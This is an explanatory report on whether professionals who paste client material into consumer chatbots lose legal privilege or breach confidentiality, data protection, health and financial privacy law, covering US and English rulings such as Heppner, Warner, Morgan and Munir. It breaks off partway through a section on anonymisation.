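When a solicitor pastes a client letter into ChatGPT, the letter is already in the firm's email and document system, so pasting it creates another copy that could leak or be stolen. The firm also has more control over its email: it chose the service, can see who signs in and can shut an account within minutes. It can do none of those things with a solicitor's personal chatbot account, which is more like private webmail.

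## Whether using a chatbot gives up confidentiality and legal privilege

The other parent in a custody dispute might be able to get the solicitor's chat history through a court order, without stealing it. Legal privilege would usually prevent this, but an opponent can argue that the solicitor ended the privilege by pasting the letter into a chatbot. American judges have ruled on similar arguments since February 2026, mostly in cases where people typed in their own material. In England, the only judicial comment is a remark by a tribunal that did not have to decide the point.

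### The tests for privilege and waiver

In English law, legal advice privilege and litigation privilege both depend on confidentiality. Birketts' *Using AI and the risk of waiving legal privilege* explains that a client may lose privilege when someone shares the advice with a third party and nobody controls or protects it any longer. But English courts have long let a client show a privileged document in confidence to a few chosen people and still withhold it from everyone else, as the Court of Appeal did in *Gotha City v Sotheby's*. An English court should therefore want to know who can read text entered into a chatbot and what the provider has promised to do with it.

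In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Rakoff set out the three elements of attorney-client privilege in US federal courts. The communication must be between client and lawyer, they must have meant it to be confidential and kept it so, and its purpose must be to get or give legal advice. Judges read the privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence out of court. A client who repeats the advice to an outsider normally waives the privilege. The *Kovel* rule, named after a 1961 case, makes an exception for helpers the lawyer needs in order to advise, such as an accountant.

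American law separately protects work product, which is material prepared because of a current or expected lawsuit. Under Rule 26(b)(3) of the federal civil rules, one side ordinarily cannot obtain work product prepared by the other side or its representative. This protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege, because showing work product to an outsider waives it only if the outsider is the opponent or if the opponent becomes much more likely to obtain it. But it also covers less, since, as Curl and Kshirsagar point out, someone who wants help with a contract or a tax question and expects no lawsuit has only the attorney-client privilege.

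### *Heppner*: a client who used Claude on his own

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. Though he had lawyers, he used Claude on his own initiative to write reports on the facts and law he might argue in his defence. Prosecutors then charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, which he denies. When FBI agents searched his home that November, they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed privilege, and the prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge ruled.

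Heppner's lawyers argued that he had typed in things they had told him, that he had written the reports to talk to them, and that he had later shared the contents with them. They conceded they had not directed him to use Claude. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government from the bench on 10 February 2026 and gave written reasons a week later.

Rakoff held that Claude is not a lawyer and that this alone defeated the claim of privilege. He also held that the exchanges were not confidential, relying on Anthropic's privacy policy. In that policy, Anthropic told users that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena. Finally, he held that Heppner had not gone to Claude for legal advice. He thought this was perhaps a closer call, but Claude disclaims giving legal advice, and when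 prosecutors asked whether it could give any, it recommended a qualified attorney.

Rakoff's point about training looks weaker than he presented it, because he cited the February 2025 policy and Anthropic did not start training on individuals' chats by default until September 2025. The policy's clause on disclosure to third parties supports his argument better.

Two short passages in the opinion matter to professionals. In one, Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have worked like a skilled professional acting as the lawyers' agent under the *Kovel* rule. In the other, a footnote, he held that even if the information from the lawyers was privileged when Heppner received it, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. The footnote is the part of *Heppner* closest to the family's letter, because it concerns advice that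 was already privileged when somebody typed it in.

Rakoff also refused to treat the documents as work product. Heppner had written them on his own, and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time, although they later affected it. Another judge in the same district had earlier protected material that a party prepared without a lawyer's direction. Rakoff disagreed with that decision, reasoning that the doctrine exists to give lawyers a private space to prepare. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls this half of the ruling surprising.

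### *Warner*: the opposite result on work product

Anthony Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, reached the opposite result on work product on 10 February, the same day as Rakoff's bench ruling. Patti's order bears that date, although the National Law Review gives the date as 17 February. Neither judge was responding to the other, and a week later Rakoff still described the question in his case as apparently new to American courts.

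In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Sohyon Warner was suing two companies without a lawyer, and the companies asked for all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti denied the request, first because it came 18 days after the deadline for gathering evidence. He added that the material was irrelevant or, at best, too marginal to justify the trouble, and that in any case it was her work product.

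The companies replied that Warner had waived work-product protection by using ChatGPT. Patti rejected this argument because waiver requires disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, and chatbots are "tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in the background". He agreed with Warner that the companies' theory would end work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment. He also noted that the companies had no evidence that she had uploaded documents marked confidential.

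*Warner* helps professionals less than its best-known phrase suggests. The missed deadline was enough reason to deny most of the companies' motion, so Patti's reasoning about chatbots is an alternative ground. That reasoning also covers only work product. Patti did not decide whether using ChatGPT waives attorney-client privilege, and he cited earlier cases in which voluntary disclosure to a third party did waive it. A lawyer who had pasted in a letter of advice about a will could not rely on the decision to argue that the letter was still privileged.

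### What American courts did next

*Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), decided in Colorado on 30 March, is the fullest response to *Heppner* so far. Archie Morgan, who had no lawyer, was suing a former employer, V2X, for discrimination. V2X wanted to know which AI tool he was using and to restrict what he could put into it. Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell held that Morgan's AI-assisted preparation could be work product. She distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case about a man who had acted independently of his lawyer, whereas someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate.

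Dominguez Braswell also doubted that a provider's access to the text ends its confidentiality. She observed that Google has access to millions of people's emails, and courts have not held that everyone with a Gmail account has forfeited all privacy. She thought the case for privacy might be stronger with chatbots, because their makers design them to encourage people to disclose things. An opponent is also very unlikely to see the text unless a court compels someone to produce it.

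Yet she barred Morgan from entering V2X's confidential documents into ordinary chatbots. He could use a tool for them only if its provider had agreed by contract not to train on the text, to disclose it only where the service required it, and to delete it on request. He had to keep written proof of those terms. She acknowledged that this ruled out most free and cheap tools, and that a business account might cost more than he could pay. He also had to name any tool he had already used on the documents.

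For a professional, the second half of *Morgan* matters more than the first. Morgan could choose to risk his notes on his own case, but V2X's documents contained other people's secrets, as does the family's letter. The judge was unusually sympathetic to chatbot users but still would not allow such material into a free account.

Later rulings have mostly followed the same division. On 3 June, a Texas judge privately reviewed a non-lawyer's withheld ChatGPT conversations and held that they could be work product (Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026). The plaintiff still had to disclose which documents obtained in the lawsuit had been entered into the chatbot (National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*, 2026). That month, a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for an OpenAI user's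 ChatGPT records, treating them as legal research and work product (The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, 2026).

In a loan dispute, Massachusetts judge Debra Squires-Lee rejected the plaintiff's claim that results from ChatGPT were work product, according to New England Biz Law Update (2026). The plaintiff had emailed the loan documents to his girlfriend, who ran them through ChatGPT and sent back a draft reply. His lawyer was not involved. The judge distinguished *Morgan*, where the plaintiff had prepared the material himself.

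In *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*, the defendant wanted to withhold all its exchanges with AI platforms. In October a federal court in Florida held that work product protection can cover such material even if no lawyer directed it, but that the defendant must show that it prepared each document for litigation. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) quotes the court's view that using AI "does not automatically establish either discoverability or protection". This approach is sensible, but it would be laborious for a firm with two years of chats to sort through.

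Expert witnesses get less protection. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered a party to hand over the prompts its expert had used to narrow down the documents for her report. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* explains that the judge regarded the prompts as part of the expert's method, then put the order on hold while the party objected. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a similar decision by a district judge in a case where nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. An accountant or doctor who gives expert evidence should therefore expect an American opponent to ask for the chats.

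Judges have been strictest about protective orders, which limit what each side may do with the other's confidential documents. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, the court barred "open-loop" AI tools for all material exchanged in the case and required closed ones, as Smith (2026) reports in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*. In the newest ruling, on 2 December, a Kansas magistrate judge found that Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb was suing over a trademark, had broken such an order by giving OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files had stayed on his own drive, but he conceded that Codex had reviewed an expert report, according to Robinson (2026) in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*. The same reasoning could apply to a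 solicitor who lets an AI assistant read a client folder, even if the solicitor never pastes any text into it.

All of these are decisions by trial-level judges, and none binds a judge in another court.

### *Munir*: a remark about the public domain

The Upper Tribunal decided *Munir* on 17 November 2025, before any of these American rulings, although the case has a 2026 citation. Osborne Clarke's *Dispute resolution* describes it as the first direct comment by an English court or tribunal on how putting privileged material into an AI tool affects privilege.

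The Upper Tribunal was deciding whether to refer legal advisers to their regulators for citing non-existent cases. Nobody had claimed privilege over a chat, and no opponent had asked to see one. The judges learned about the uploads only because they asked one adviser how he used ChatGPT. They introduced their remark with the words "We also observe". English lawyers call such a remark *obiter*, meaning that a later court may find it persuasive but need not follow it. The official headnote omits those words and extends the remark from client letters and Home Office decisions to "confidential documents" in general, so someone who reads only the headnote could mistake the remark for a firm rule.

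The remark also does not distinguish the adviser's emails explaining decisions to clients, which were probably privileged, from the Home Office's decision letters, which were not privileged because the opposing side wrote them. The adviser still owed his clients confidentiality about the letters.

The weakest step in the tribunal's reasoning is treating text uploaded to ChatGPT as being in the public domain. The public cannot look up an ordinary chat that its owner has not shared. The adviser gave the text to one company, and under the English rule on limited sharing, the outcome should depend on whether that company received it in confidence. The consumer terms make this doubtful because they allow training and human review. A court could therefore use this better argument to reach the tribunal's result for a free account. The same argument would justify the tribunal's preference for Copilot,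 at least in its business version.

The decision and its headnote differ slightly on reporting. The judges wrote that a professional who uploads such material needs to tell their regulator and would "be advised to consult" the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. According to the headnote, the Information Commissioner should always receive a referral, and the SRA may need one too. A firm that discovers an upload would be prudent to follow the stricter version.

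### Whether *Heppner* reaches a lawyer's own use

*Heppner* concerned a client's own use of a chatbot. It is still disputed and undecided whether the ruling also applies to a lawyer who pastes in a client's letter. Bloomberg Government's *Client's AI Chats Aren't Privileged. What's the Rule for Counsel?* leaves the question to future cases and warns that a lawyer who uses AI carelessly may lose both the client's case and a malpractice suit.

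Two of Rakoff's three reasons would not apply to the family's letter, because it was already a communication between lawyer and client and its purpose was legal advice. An opponent would have to rely on the remaining reason, the lack of confidentiality, and on the footnote about waiver.

The family could reasonably reply to the footnote that Heppner gave up his own privilege, whereas they did not know about the chat. Privilege belongs to the client, and a lawyer who discloses advice by mistake or without authority does not always waive it. But courts often hold clients to what their lawyers do in running a case, and if a letter became public, it would no longer be confidential, no matter who released it.

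If privilege failed, an American lawyer could still rely on work-product protection in a pending case. The lawyer's own prompts satisfy even Rakoff's test, because the lawyer wrote them, and sharing them with the provider does not disclose them to the opponent. The protection does not cover prompts for drafting a will or a contract, because they are not written for litigation.

According to the National Law Review, *Heppner* depended on two facts, and changing either would change the analysis: the consumer terms allowed training and disclosure, and no lawyer directed the chatbot's use. When a lawyer uses a free account, only the second fact is different. That may be enough for privilege, given Rakoff's comment about agents, but a *Kovel* accountant keeps the client's information confidential, and a provider operating under consumer terms has not clearly agreed to do so.

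### The case against *Heppner*, and the replies

Curl and Kshirsagar accept the outcome in *Heppner* but think Rakoff should have stopped after finding that Claude is not a lawyer. They compare Heppner to someone who writes notes about a case on a legal pad or discusses it with a knowledgeable friend. Neither the notes nor the conversation would have been privileged, and a judge could have decided that without reading a privacy policy.

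They also find the opinion inconsistent. Rakoff treated Claude as software when he considered whether it could have a professional relationship with Heppner, but on confidentiality he reasoned that Heppner had "shared" his secrets with a third party.

Curl and Kshirsagar's strongest legal point comes from a 2024 ruling on email by the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Rakoff. The court held that Google's terms of service, which told users what the company might review, did not extinguish a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails against the government. It is hard to see why Anthropic's terms should then have settled the matter for Heppner. Curl and Kshirsagar want judges to ask what the person did and why: whether they prepared the material for a lawyer, whether it reveals privileged communications, and whether they took reasonable steps to keep it confidential.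 Quinn Emanuel, the firm that defended Heppner, has since made a similar argument in *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026), which treats AI platforms as tools under existing privilege doctrine.

Rakoff had anticipated the comparison with software. He wrote that using an online word processor is not in itself privileged and that all recognised privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties and can be disciplined. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the result by treating the chatbot as a party to the conversation. For clients, this is a good answer to the webmail argument. A client's email to a lawyer is privileged because a lawyer receives it and Google merely carries it, whereas Heppner's prompts were meant for Claude to answer.

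The answer works less well against a lawyer, because a chatbot asked to shorten the solicitor's letter is editing a communication meant for the client, much as a typist or a spelling checker would. The email decision also has a weakness. It concerned government searches, and an expectation of privacy against the police is not quite the confidentiality that privilege requires. Dominguez Braswell, who used similar cases in *Morgan*, conceded that searches have a wholly different legal framework.

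The critics are right that storage by a vendor should not end privilege, and Rakoff went further than his case required when he relied on the privacy policy. But that does not make a consumer account safe. Curl and Kshirsagar's own test requires the protections that lawyers already get from cloud services. A solicitor who knew that contractors might read the chat would also struggle to show that using the chatbot was a reasonable step.

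### Professional duty when privilege survives

Even if a court rules that the family's letter is still privileged and the other parent cannot use it, the solicitor may have broken the duty of confidentiality by giving it to OpenAI without asking the family. The SRA's code requires solicitors to keep clients' affairs confidential unless the law requires or permits disclosure or the client consents. A regulator can act on a breach even if no opponent sees the text.

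The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states have adapted, addressed chatbots in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. Under the opinion, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a tool that learns from what users enter. The lawyer has to explain why the tool is useful, what information will go into it, and how others might use that information against the client. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. Curl and Kshirsagar see the opinion as an extension of the earlier Formal Opinion 477R, which allows lawyers to send client information electronically if they take reasonable steps to protect it, vet their vendors and, where appropriate, discuss the risks with the client.

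ABA opinions are advisory, and the consent rule in Opinion 512 depends on whether the chatbot trains on what the lawyer enters. An American lawyer who has opted out of training could argue that the rule no longer applies, but would still have to read the provider's terms and judge whether the remaining risks, including human review and data retention, were reasonable.

British guidance, such as the SRA's warning notice and the advice to judges on public chatbots, focuses less on consent and more on the choice of tool. Neither document determines whether privilege is lost, but a solicitor who ignored the warning notice would find it hard to claim ignorance before a disciplinary tribunal.

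Such a case may begin with a self-report, as in *Munir*. The adviser also held a solicitor's practising certificate, so he answered to two regulators. He had already reported himself to both over the false citation when the judges asked him about ChatGPT. He told them he now realised that uploading the client emails and decision letters was a data breach, and that he would inform the clients and both regulators. Since he had reported himself, the judges made no referral. According to Legal Futures, the SRA already had investigations into AI misuse under way by the time it issued its warning notice.

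## What data protection and health privacy law require

Data protection law also covers the family's letter. It protects the child and both parents, whether or not they are clients, and a regulator can enforce it even if no one sues. The EU's main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). After Brexit, the UK kept a version with nearly the same wording and article numbers, so most of the analysis below applies to both.

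The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. The exemption probably covers someone who pastes a friend's message into ChatGPT to work out a reply, but it doesn't cover a solicitor doing paid work for a client.

### Who answers for the letter

The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, who handle the data on a controller's instructions. The solicitor's firm is the controller of the personal data in the letter because it decided to hold the family's details to advise them. A solicitor who practises alone is personally the controller.

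The firm would struggle to rely on a 2020 UK Supreme Court decision to avoid liability for the solicitor, even if the solicitor broke its rules. The court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who had published colleagues' payroll data out of spite, whereas the solicitor was trying to get the firm's work done faster.

OpenAI's role depends on the account. Under a business account, the provider normally agrees to act as a processor. Article 28 requires a contract in which the processor promises to follow the controller's documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, keep the data secure, get permission before using subcontractors, delete or return the data at the end, and submit to audits. A personal account includes none of these promises to the firm, which isn't a party to the terms. The provider also decides for itself how long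 to keep chats, whether to train on them and who reviews them, so it is acting as a controller.

If OpenAI is a processor, the firm has broken Article 28 by using it without the required contract. If OpenAI is a controller, which fits the consumer terms better, Article 28 doesn't apply, but the firm has to justify giving the letter to another company for that company's own purposes.

A regulator could also find the firm and OpenAI jointly responsible for the upload of client data. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that an online shop with a Facebook "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook. If the same reasoning applied to the upload, the firm would need an arrangement with OpenAI dividing up their duties, which it also lacks.

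### Whether the firm had a lawful reason

A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 for anything it does with personal data. Consent would work if people gave it freely and knew what they were agreeing to, but nobody asked this family. The firm's contract with its client doesn't help much, because that basis covers only parties to the contract, and the letter also describes a child and the other parent.

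That leaves legitimate interests, the basis a firm would most likely argue. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained how the three-step test for this basis applies to AI models in a formal opinion (EDPB, 2024). First, the interest must be lawful, clearly described, and real rather than hypothetical. Second, the organisation must show that it needs to use the data to serve that interest. Third, it must show that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh the interest. The opinion is about companies that develop and deploy models, and its examples of a legitimate interest include a chat feature that helps users, but the same three steps apply to a solicitor.

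Saving time on a long letter easily passes the first step. The second is much harder to pass, because the solicitor could have shortened the letter by hand, used an approved tool, or removed the names. At the third step, the firm would have to defend exposing a child's medical details to a company the family had never heard of to save perhaps twenty minutes. Officials are in an even worse position, because public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests when they carry out their tasks.

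The diagnosis needs a further justification under Article 9, which prohibits the use of health data and other special categories unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers data needed to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim, and a solicitor in a custody case could reasonably rely on it when advising the family. It probably doesn't cover sending the diagnosis to OpenAI, because the solicitor needed the diagnosis to give advice but didn't need to share it to shorten a letter. Doctors and social workers have an exception for health and social care, but it applies only if someone bound by professional secrecy remains responsible for the data.

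Two more principles apply to the letter. Purpose limitation means that data collected for one purpose can't be used for an incompatible one. Editing a letter of advice is arguably part of giving the advice, but training a commercial model isn't. Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the task requires, and cutting a letter to half its length doesn't require a child's name.

### Security and transfers abroad

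Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk but doesn't prohibit any particular product. A firm can't monitor an employee's consumer chatbot account, require two-factor authentication on it, or close it. The firm could argue that a large provider protects its servers better than a small office does, and it may well be right, but this wouldn't give the firm control over the account.

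Under OpenAI's consumer terms, the company a user contracts with depends on the user's country, and this affects who must justify sending client data abroad. A solicitor in London contracts with OpenAI's Delaware company, so a client's letter goes straight to an American recipient. The solicitor's firm would need a recognised ground for the transfer, such as the recipient's membership of the UK's data-sharing scheme with the United States, or approved contract clauses. A solicitor in Dublin contracts with OpenAI Ireland, so the letter first goes to a recipient inside the EU. If OpenAI Ireland then sends it to the United States, OpenAI Ireland must justify that transfer.

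This problem is much more serious with some providers. In February 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), warned people to think hard before giving personal information to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. It also said that entering information about other people could break privacy law, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog warns about uploading info to DeepSeek*. Security Management reported that the AP questioned whether DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had enough safeguards for people to keep control of data sent outside the EU.

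### When an upload is a breach the firm must report

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk (Article 33). If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

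If the firm's IT manager finds the letter in the solicitor's chat history at nine on a Monday morning, the firm has until about nine on Thursday to report the breach. It might face an argument that the 72 hours began earlier, because the solicitor knew about the upload from the beginning but may not have recognised it as a breach.

According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Caution* (2024), whether an unlawful upload counts as a data breach depends on the employer's rules. If employees enter personal data into a chatbot against those rules, the organisation has had a data breach. If the organisation's policy allows it, there is no breach to report, but the use is often still illegal. A firm therefore can't escape liability simply by permitting the practice.

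The AP's distinction is clear when an employer has an AI policy and harder to apply without one. A solicitor who practises alone sets the rules and can hardly break them, so on this reasoning the upload would be unlawful but not a data breach. Pinsent Masons point out in their commentary on the warning that many businesses have no AI policy. It isn't obvious whether an employee's upload at such a business is unauthorised. In *Munir*, the immigration adviser called his own uploads a data breach, and the judges accepted that description without examining it.

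A firm could also dispute the level of risk. European guidance accepts that a mistaken disclosure may be less serious if the controller can trust the recipient to delete the data, as it might with a regular supplier. A firm would have some basis for this argument if its solicitor had switched off training and deleted the chat within the hour. But it would still have to persuade the regulator to trust a chatbot company that owes the firm no duty of confidence, and the document concerns a child's health. Reporting seems safer, and Nienke Kingma, a data protection lawyer at Pinsent Masons, warns that failing to notify can itself lead to a fine.

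### What the Dutch regulator has recorded

The AP published its warning in August 2024 after several organisations had reported breaches involving chatbots. In one, an employee of a general practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot against the practice's rules. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* identifies the employee as a doctor's assistant. The AP called sharing such data with a technology company a major violation of the patients' privacy. In another case, someone at a telecoms company had entered a file that included customers' addresses. Both cases counted as breaches because the data had gone to the chatbot's provider. The AP didn't say that any outsider had seen it.

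By late December 2025, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) had recorded dozens of chatbot breaches that year, which it described as a sharp increase, according to Rankiteo's *Municipality of Eindhoven* (2025), a summary of Dutch press coverage prompted by one city's uploads.

*AI vergroot risico's rond phishing en datalekken* (2026), the annual breach report that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published in July, counts 39,407 breaches reported in 2025, up from 37,839 the year before. It gives no figure for breaches in which staff put personal data into chatbots, and its chapter on AI covers criminals who use the technology to write convincing fake messages. Letters account for 25,189 of the reports (64%), emails for 4,245 and cyberattacks for 2,428. No category covers chatbot uploads, though some may be among the 4,074 reports filed under "other".

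If "dozens" means fewer than a hundred, chatbots caused at most one reported breach in 400. That proportion probably reflects how rarely such breaches are detected more than how rarely they happen. Someone who opens a practice's misaddressed letter may well complain, but when an assistant pastes a patient's notes into a personal chatbot account at home, neither the practice nor the patient has any way of seeing it.

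### Changes to the European rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would extend the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and require organisations to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to create a *high* risk, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). The conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* report that Europe's data protection authorities support both changes but oppose other parts of the package.

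The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They also want a 96-hour deadline for reporting data breaches (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026), but the law has not changed yet. Talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), and its members have tabled over 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions, by noyb's count (*Ranking*, 2026).

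Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects the extra day to make "very little difference for most companies", because a first report is always sketchy and the details follow later. The higher threshold matters more. A letter about a child's diagnosis might still qualify as high risk, but the telecoms company's file of addresses might not. Regulators would then learn even less about how often staff use chatbots this way.

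Another proposal would let organisations process sensitive data when they develop and operate AI systems. The governments have added safeguards to it, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). It could eventually give providers a firmer legal basis for processing health data that turns up in their systems, but it wouldn't give the solicitor's firm a contract with OpenAI.

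The UK has already amended its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, most of whose data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. The Act lets organisations skip the balancing step for certain "recognised legitimate interests", including safeguarding vulnerable people. A social worker might try to rely on this for case notes about a child at risk, but would still have to show that the upload was necessary for safeguarding. The Act leaves the 72-hour deadline unchanged.

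### American health records

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Its main health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle patient records for them. HIPAA usually doesn't protect a diagnosis in a family lawyer's letter, even though it protects the same diagnosis in a hospital's files, because the lawyer got the information from the client and isn't working for the hospital.

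HIPAA calls a company that receives or stores patient records on a care provider's behalf a business associate. The care provider must have a business associate agreement with the company before sending it any records. This contract lists what the company may do with the records and forbids everything else. The company must protect the records, report any misuse, hold its subcontractors to the same terms, and return or destroy the records when the contract ends, if it can. The company also becomes directly answerable to the federal health department. The agreement serves much the same purpose as a contract under Article 28 of the GDPR.

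A consumer chatbot account, free or paid, does not come with a business associate agreement. Its terms let the provider use chats for its own purposes, which such an agreement would prohibit.

If a clinician pastes consultation notes into a personal chatbot account to get a referral letter, HIPAA doesn't permit the disclosure unless the patient has signed an authorization. Clinicians can share records with one another to treat a patient, but the chatbot company isn't providing treatment. HIPAA presumes that a disclosure it doesn't permit is a breach. The employer must then notify the patient unless it can show a low probability that the data was compromised, after considering at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the notes are, who received them, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed them, and how far the employer has reduced the risk.

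An employer could make a reasonable argument on the last two if the clinician had turned off training and deleted the chat immediately, but it would have trouble proving that nobody at the chatbot provider had read the chat. Employers must also discipline staff who break the privacy rules, so the clinician may be disciplined even if the patient is not harmed.

Clinicians can confuse two similarly named products that OpenAI launched in January 2026. ChatGPT Health is part of its consumer service and lets people connect their own medical records and ask about them. OpenAI promised not to train its main models on those chats. HIPAA generally doesn't apply, because the patient chose to share the records and OpenAI isn't working for a hospital. ChatGPT for Healthcare is for hospitals, and OpenAI will sign a business associate agreement for it. A doctor who put patients' notes into ChatGPT Health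 because of its name would be in the same legal position as with any other free account.

### Financial and student records in the United States

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act treats accountants who prepare tax returns as financial institutions, along with lenders and many financial advisers. They may give clients' financial details to a service provider, but they must choose one that can protect the data and bind it by contract to do so. A separate federal statute makes it a crime for tax preparers to knowingly or recklessly disclose a client's return information without consent or another legal ground. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act covers schools and universities that take federal education money. They can share student records with an outside company without consent if the company does work their own staff would otherwise do and the school directly controls how the company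 uses the records, but a school doesn't have that control when a teacher uses a personal chatbot account.

### Australian federal guidance

Australia's Privacy Act has no separate category of processor, so the federal regulator concentrates on whether an organisation had grounds to disclose personal information to a chatbot. In October 2024 it advised organisations to keep personal information out of public chatbots. Le adds that an organisation may also be using the information for a second purpose, or collecting new information when the chatbot produces an answer about someone. Le recommends a privacy impact assessment before staff use public tools, and privacy notices that tell customers about the AI. The car insurer in Le's example banned staff from uploading personal information but let them use individual accounts for routine summaries. That distinction was difficult to maintain because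 an insurer's routine documents are mostly about its customers.

### Where the rules agree and where they differ

All of these laws require some legal justification before identifiable client data goes to an outside company, though none mentions chatbots or prohibits consumer accounts as such. A consumer account rarely provides that justification. The laws differ more on what happens after the data is sent.

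| Law | What the organisation needs first | When it must report an upload |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection law | A processor contract, or a legal basis for giving the data to another controller | To the regulator within 72 hours, unless risk is unlikely; to the people affected if the risk is high |
| US health privacy law | A business associate agreement or the patient's authorization | To patients within 60 days, unless compromise is improbable; to the health department as well, yearly for small breaches |
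| US financial privacy law | A contract that requires the provider to protect the data | To the Federal Trade Commission within 30 days, for firms it regulates, if the breach exposes unencrypted data on 500 or more consumers |
| US student privacy law | Consent, or direct control over the provider's use of the records | No federal deadline, though state law may set one |
| Australian federal law | Consent, or a purpose that permits the disclosure | To the regulator and the people affected, if serious harm is likely, after up to 30 days' assessment |

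An upload is easiest to justify legally when an adult client knows which service the professional wants to use, understands what the provider may do with the text, and agrees, as a client with a simple tax question might. Such consent could supply both the legal basis and the special-category condition under the GDPR, although the firm would still have security duties. Consent doesn't work for the family's letter, because the child is too young to give it and the other parent, who is on the opposite side of the case, would refuse. Removing the names might take a document outside some of these laws, but only if nobody can reasonably work out who it describes.

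### Fines and other sanctions

This report can't give a confirmed example of a regulator fining an organisation because someone put client data into a chatbot, though some may have done so. The Dutch regulator's report for 2025 mentions one fine that followed a breach investigation, against HAN University of Applied Sciences, but doesn't connect it with a chatbot. The regulator's 2024 warning mentions no fine for either the general practice or the telecoms company, and Le doesn't mention a penalty for the insurer. The Victorian regulator ordered a government department to block chatbots after a child protection worker used one.

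The nearest American precedent is a 2016 settlement in which Oregon Health & Science University paid $2.7 million to end a federal investigation into several failures. One was storing the records of more than 3,000 patients on a cloud service without a business associate agreement. The settlement also covered stolen and unencrypted devices, so the missing agreement doesn't account for the whole sum. But the federal health department counted the cloud storage against the university without having to show that an outsider had read the files.

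## Whether removing names protects the client

The solicitor could delete the child's name and the family's address before pasting in the letter. If nobody could then tell whose letter it was, most of the legal and practical dangers would disappear. Whether deleting these details is enough depends on what else the letter contains and who reads it.

### Redaction, pseudonymisation and anonymisation

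Redaction means deleting details or blacking them out. Pseudonymisation replaces them with codes or invented names, while someone keeps a key that links "Child A" to the real child. Both are ways of editing a text. The text is anonymised only if nobody can identify the people in it by any means reasonably likely to be used, so removing the names from a letter may or may not anonymise it.

The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information, but it does cover pseudonymised data held by anyone who has the key. The case is harder when the recipient gets the coded text without the key, as OpenAI would if the solicitor pasted in a letter about "Child A".

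In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving a recipient of pseudonymised data (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, press release, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

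The court held that coded data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person", because the coding may prevent an outsider from identifying anyone. According to Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*, the test is whether the recipient could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. But the court judged the SRB's duty to inform people from the SRB's own position when it collected their comments. The SRB therefore had to tell them about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not have identified them.

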